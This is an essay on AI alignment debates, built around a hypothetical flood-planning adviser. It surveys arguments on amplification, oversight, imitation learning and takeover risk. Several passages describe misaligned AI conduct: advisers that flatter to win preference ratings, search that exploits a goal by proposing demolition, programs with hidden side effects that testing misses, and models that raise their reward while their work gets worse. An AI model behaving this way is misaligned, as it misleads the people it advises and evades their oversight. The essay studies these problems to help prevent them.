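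A commenter proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking their answers against one another and against those of people who reason in protected conditions. If the answers kept agreeing as the models improved, people could act on whatever most of the models rated acceptable. Dai answered that all the models might fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought to test. This is the problem of shared errors again, and it is worse here because no later event will expose the mistake.

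By 2026, Dai had come to think that more time for reflection wouldn't be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people lack a workable moral theory, overrate their own skill at philosophy and long-range strategy, and rarely admit how much they care about status. He adds that flattery and plausible arguments easily mislead them. He is hopeful because people seem to have made progress on such flaws over a very long time, though no one knows quite how. He wants to preserve the conditions for that progress and prevent anyone from gaining the power to end it.

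Toby Ord, a philosopher who has argued for a "Long Reflection" before humanity makes irreversible choices, replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He was very sympathetic to Dai's position but wasn't sure how to make the claim "humans are bad at philosophy" meaningful. If longer reflection defines the right answer, people can be bad at philosophy only compared with how they would reason after reflecting longer. Dai's deeper worry, that the whole process might reach the wrong answer, makes sense only if something other than the process determines what is right.

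### Advice that people prefer

It is easy to test whether people prefer a model's moral advice to a respected human adviser's. A researcher can collect dilemmas, get answers from both, hide who wrote which, and ask readers to choose. If most readers choose the model's answers, that shows the model is better at writing advice that readers prefer, but not that the advice is good.

Suppose 60 percent of the townspeople favour the wall and 40 percent the floodplain. An honest adviser recommends the floodplain to everyone, while a flatterer endorses whichever plan each person favours. If people choose the adviser who agrees with them, and split evenly when both do, the flatterer wins 80 percent to 20 despite giving the two groups contradictory advice. Using those choices as a training reward would make the flatterer more skilful at flattery.

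Better tests would check the parts of the advice separately. Researchers can check its factual claims, such as how many homes builders added in similar towns. They can also test whether it is consistent. An adviser might say that moving a family is as bad as flooding two homes when a question describes the farmers as "relocated with compensation", but as bad as flooding five when it describes them as "forced off their land". If both descriptions refer to the same treatment, at least one answer must be wrong, and researchers don't need a moral theory to see this. Researchers can also ask readers to choose again after a week and after hearing the best case against the advice. Advice that readers still support is more likely to be right by the standard of reflection, though Dai's point about plausible arguments also applies to the best case against it.

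The strong students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues did worst at predicting which answers people would prefer. Those preferences weren't moral judgements, but the result suggests that a strong model doesn't automatically know what its weak teachers were trying to teach it about what is good.

### Acting well without knowing people's values in detail

A system may not need to be a superb judge of what is good. Christiano considered the possibility that a group of people who each work for one day could never learn what somebody values, because that might take years of reflection by that person or a lot of neuroscience. This would be a real obstruction to amplification, but he didn't think it was an important one.

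He argued that an agent with only a basic grasp of human preferences could still keep up with its competitors and remain under human control. Once it had enough information, it could help people get what they want. This basic grasp seems learnable, as he suggests in the Arbital essay that even a fairly weak reasoner could work out that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. At worst, an agent that didn't understand in detail what people consider terrible would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term. He thought this would be bad but not catastrophic.

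A reader of Christiano's *Capability amplification* (reposted in 2019) objected that this sounds like the genies in stories, who cause disasters by granting wishes without understanding them. Computers also think much faster than people, so formal control might not help in time. The objection is strongest when an agent acts quickly and can't undo its actions.

The flood adviser faces an easier case. It can explain that the choice depends on whether moving a family is worse than flooding 3.3 homes, and leave that judgment to the council. It can also look for plans that don't depend on that judgment. A wall with a lasting ban on new homes behind it would have an expected loss of 200 homes and move no farmers, so it is better than the floodplain however bad moving a family is. The ban would hurt the 1,500 households who would have liked to live there, and the council would have to weigh that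 instead. Still, a system could find such plans with a much less precise understanding of human values than it would need to settle the original dispute.

### Why search can lose the aim

An adviser with decent judgement may lose it as engineers make the adviser more capable. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep a system's aims in line with people's, but letting the system "think longer" might.

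Tree search compares all options by the goal it is given. If the goal is to minimise the number of flooded homes, demolishing all 2,000 homes scores better than either flood plan, because no homes are left to flood. A policy that learned from engineers would hardly ever propose this, say once in 10,000 proposals. A search that tries ten proposals would then have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. With 1,000 proposals the chance would be about 10 percent, and with 100,000 it would be close to certainty. The search would recommend demolition once it found it, because the engineers' judgement affects how often the idea is proposed but not how it is scored. Designers can add a penalty for demolition, but a stronger search will then find a proposal that exploits something else they left out.

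A person who thinks for longer uses the same good sense to judge ideas as to come up with them. Someone with an extra hour might well think of demolishing the homes, but would also think of the people living in them. Christiano hopes that a policy that starts close enough to wanting what people want will become both smarter and better aligned with them as it thinks. This depends heavily on the starting point, because an adviser that never cared about the farmers would use the extra hour to find more effective plans that still ignored them.

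Dividing the work among many people can also reintroduce search. Yudkowsky pointed out that a large enough group might search for whatever gets its members to signal approval, without any member understanding that search. It could easily manipulate people who each live for one day. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a process that optimises for bad ends. He said amplification works only if it improves ability without this kind of optimisation.

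### Checking that nothing else happened

Checking that a program did a task is easier than checking that it did nothing else. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Engineers can run it and use its success rate and number of moves as a score for training. But a program that also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals would get the same score.

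Testing the program more often may not reveal the side effect. If it sends a signal once in a million runs, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 percent chance of catching it, even if the engineers are monitoring phone signals. A flood plan poses the same problem. Auditors can check its cost and the height of its wall, but the wall's route may also have been chosen to raise the value of one developer's land, or for any of countless other purposes.

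Yudkowsky thought this gives careless developers an advantage. They can train on the score for X and stop there, while careful developers have to solve new problems before they can trust the result.

Christiano's reply had two parts. The first, which he calls *informed oversight*, deals with an action that already has a harmful side effect. A smarter agent, the overseer, examines the action and can also see how the weaker agent chose it, for example because the network that chose the action shares its parameters with a network that explains it. In the flood case, the overseer could find out that land prices had influenced the wall's route, even if they didn't appear in the plan.

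The second part concerns actions the agent hasn't taken yet. The overseer looks for situations where the agent is especially likely to do harm, tries to prove that it won't, or tries to understand its workings well enough to see why it won't. Both parts need an overseer smarter than the agent, which amplification is supposed to provide in every round. Christiano called both problems hard, though he saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

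Other people expected a larger slowdown from safety than Christiano did. He told Yudkowsky that even a method that made a system run ten times slower would almost certainly fail, because competitors wouldn't accept the delay. A reader commenting on the AlphaGo Zero essay estimated how much longer a developer would need to build a safe, highly capable system by iterated amplification than to build one as fast as possible. The reader gave only a 5 percent chance that it would take at most twice as long, and a 30 percent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These are guesses about development time and assume a narrow version of the method, but they show how much sympathetic readers could disagree.

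### How exact a copy has to be

A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would avoid hidden side effects, because it would do exactly what the person would do. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal. But real copies are imperfect, and he argued that the kind of imperfection matters more than the amount. A copy that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, while one that people merely couldn't distinguish from him might have any side effect that people can't detect.

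Copying a person perfectly may also take more ability than outperforming them. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to beat the Go master Shusaku than to imitate him so well that no scholar could tell the difference. An AI that could copy a person perfectly would therefore have to be extremely capable already, and developers would need some other way to trust it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to train copies that make plenty of ordinary mistakes but don't pursue harmful aims.

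*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short 2019 essay by Krueger, describes how an ordinary mistake in learning could produce a harmful aim. People decide partly by planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions will probably also learn something like the planning, though not exactly. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or care about a goal only up to a point, and the model might learn a version without those limits. Krueger argues that such a planner could acquire dangerous intermediate goals. He was quite uncertain how serious the problem is, and noted that the errors might be harmless or that designers might rule out models that plan.

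Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this argument along with five others. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation, so training would work against it. They add that Krueger's argument assumes a model that is clever enough to take over the world but can't tell human planning from perfect planning. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good.

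The strength of this rebuttal depends on the training data. Suppose the engineers count flood damage only for the first thirty years, and a model could learn either that rule or one with no time limit. Each rule gives a 99 percent probability to the plan it favours. In any report where the rules favour different plans, the engineers' choice multiplies the odds in favour of the thirty-year rule by 99.

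| Reports in which the two rules disagree | Odds for the thirty-year rule, starting from even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 |
| 3 | about 970,000 to 1 |

Even if the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for the rule without a limit because it is simpler, two such reports are enough to make the other rule more probable. Cohen and Hutter are right that a good learner will make this correction whenever the data allow it. But if both rules make the same predictions throughout the data, the model may learn the simpler one, and the difference will appear only when the adviser advises a town unlike any in the records.

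Cohen and Hutter think that even then the model would have to be oddly cumbersome, imitating people in most situations and planning without limits in a few. That is a fair reply to the concern about an extreme takeover plan, but a weaker one to the concern about a slightly wrong horizon, which could fit every report as well as the right one. Their conclusion also concerns human extinction, and an adviser can get the farmers' interests wrong without coming close to causing that.

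Their starting point also applies less well to amplification. They can appeal to the long historical record of human behaviour, but a model trained by iterated amplification soon imitates large groups of its own earlier copies, and those groups have no comparable record.

In an interview, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet produced minds with hundreds of other goals. Christiano replied that evolution made no effort to prevent this. His reply suggests that trainers could address the gaps in the data by deliberately including situations in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, and by using an overseer nearly as capable as the system in training. For the flood adviser, they would write cases in which a wall lasts thirty-five years, though such cases help only with substitutes somebody has thought of.

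### When the score and the intention separate

Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation. They point out that a system that learns from rewards may fully understand what people want and still choose whichever actions earn the reward. Most methods that take a policy beyond its human starting point use some kind of reward.

Small, controlled experiments in 2025 and 2026 have shown that a model's score can improve while its work gets worse by the standard people intended. In the MONA tests, models trained with ordinary RL earned higher rewards for worse code. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, the judge's ratings kept rising after accuracy started to fall. Neither experiment shows how often this happens in practice.

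In both cases, researchers could see the problem because they had a second measure that wasn't used in training, namely better tests for the code and correct answers for the mathematics. A town doesn't have the correct value of a farm to check against, but it could keep some of its own considered judgments out of training. One council would rate the adviser's recommendations for training. A second council, with different members, would spend a month on a small sample of them, and its verdicts would never reach the adviser. If the first council's approval kept rising while the second's fell, the adviser would probably be learning to please the first council. If both rose together, that would be good evidence against flattery, though the councils might still share a blind spot about the farmers.
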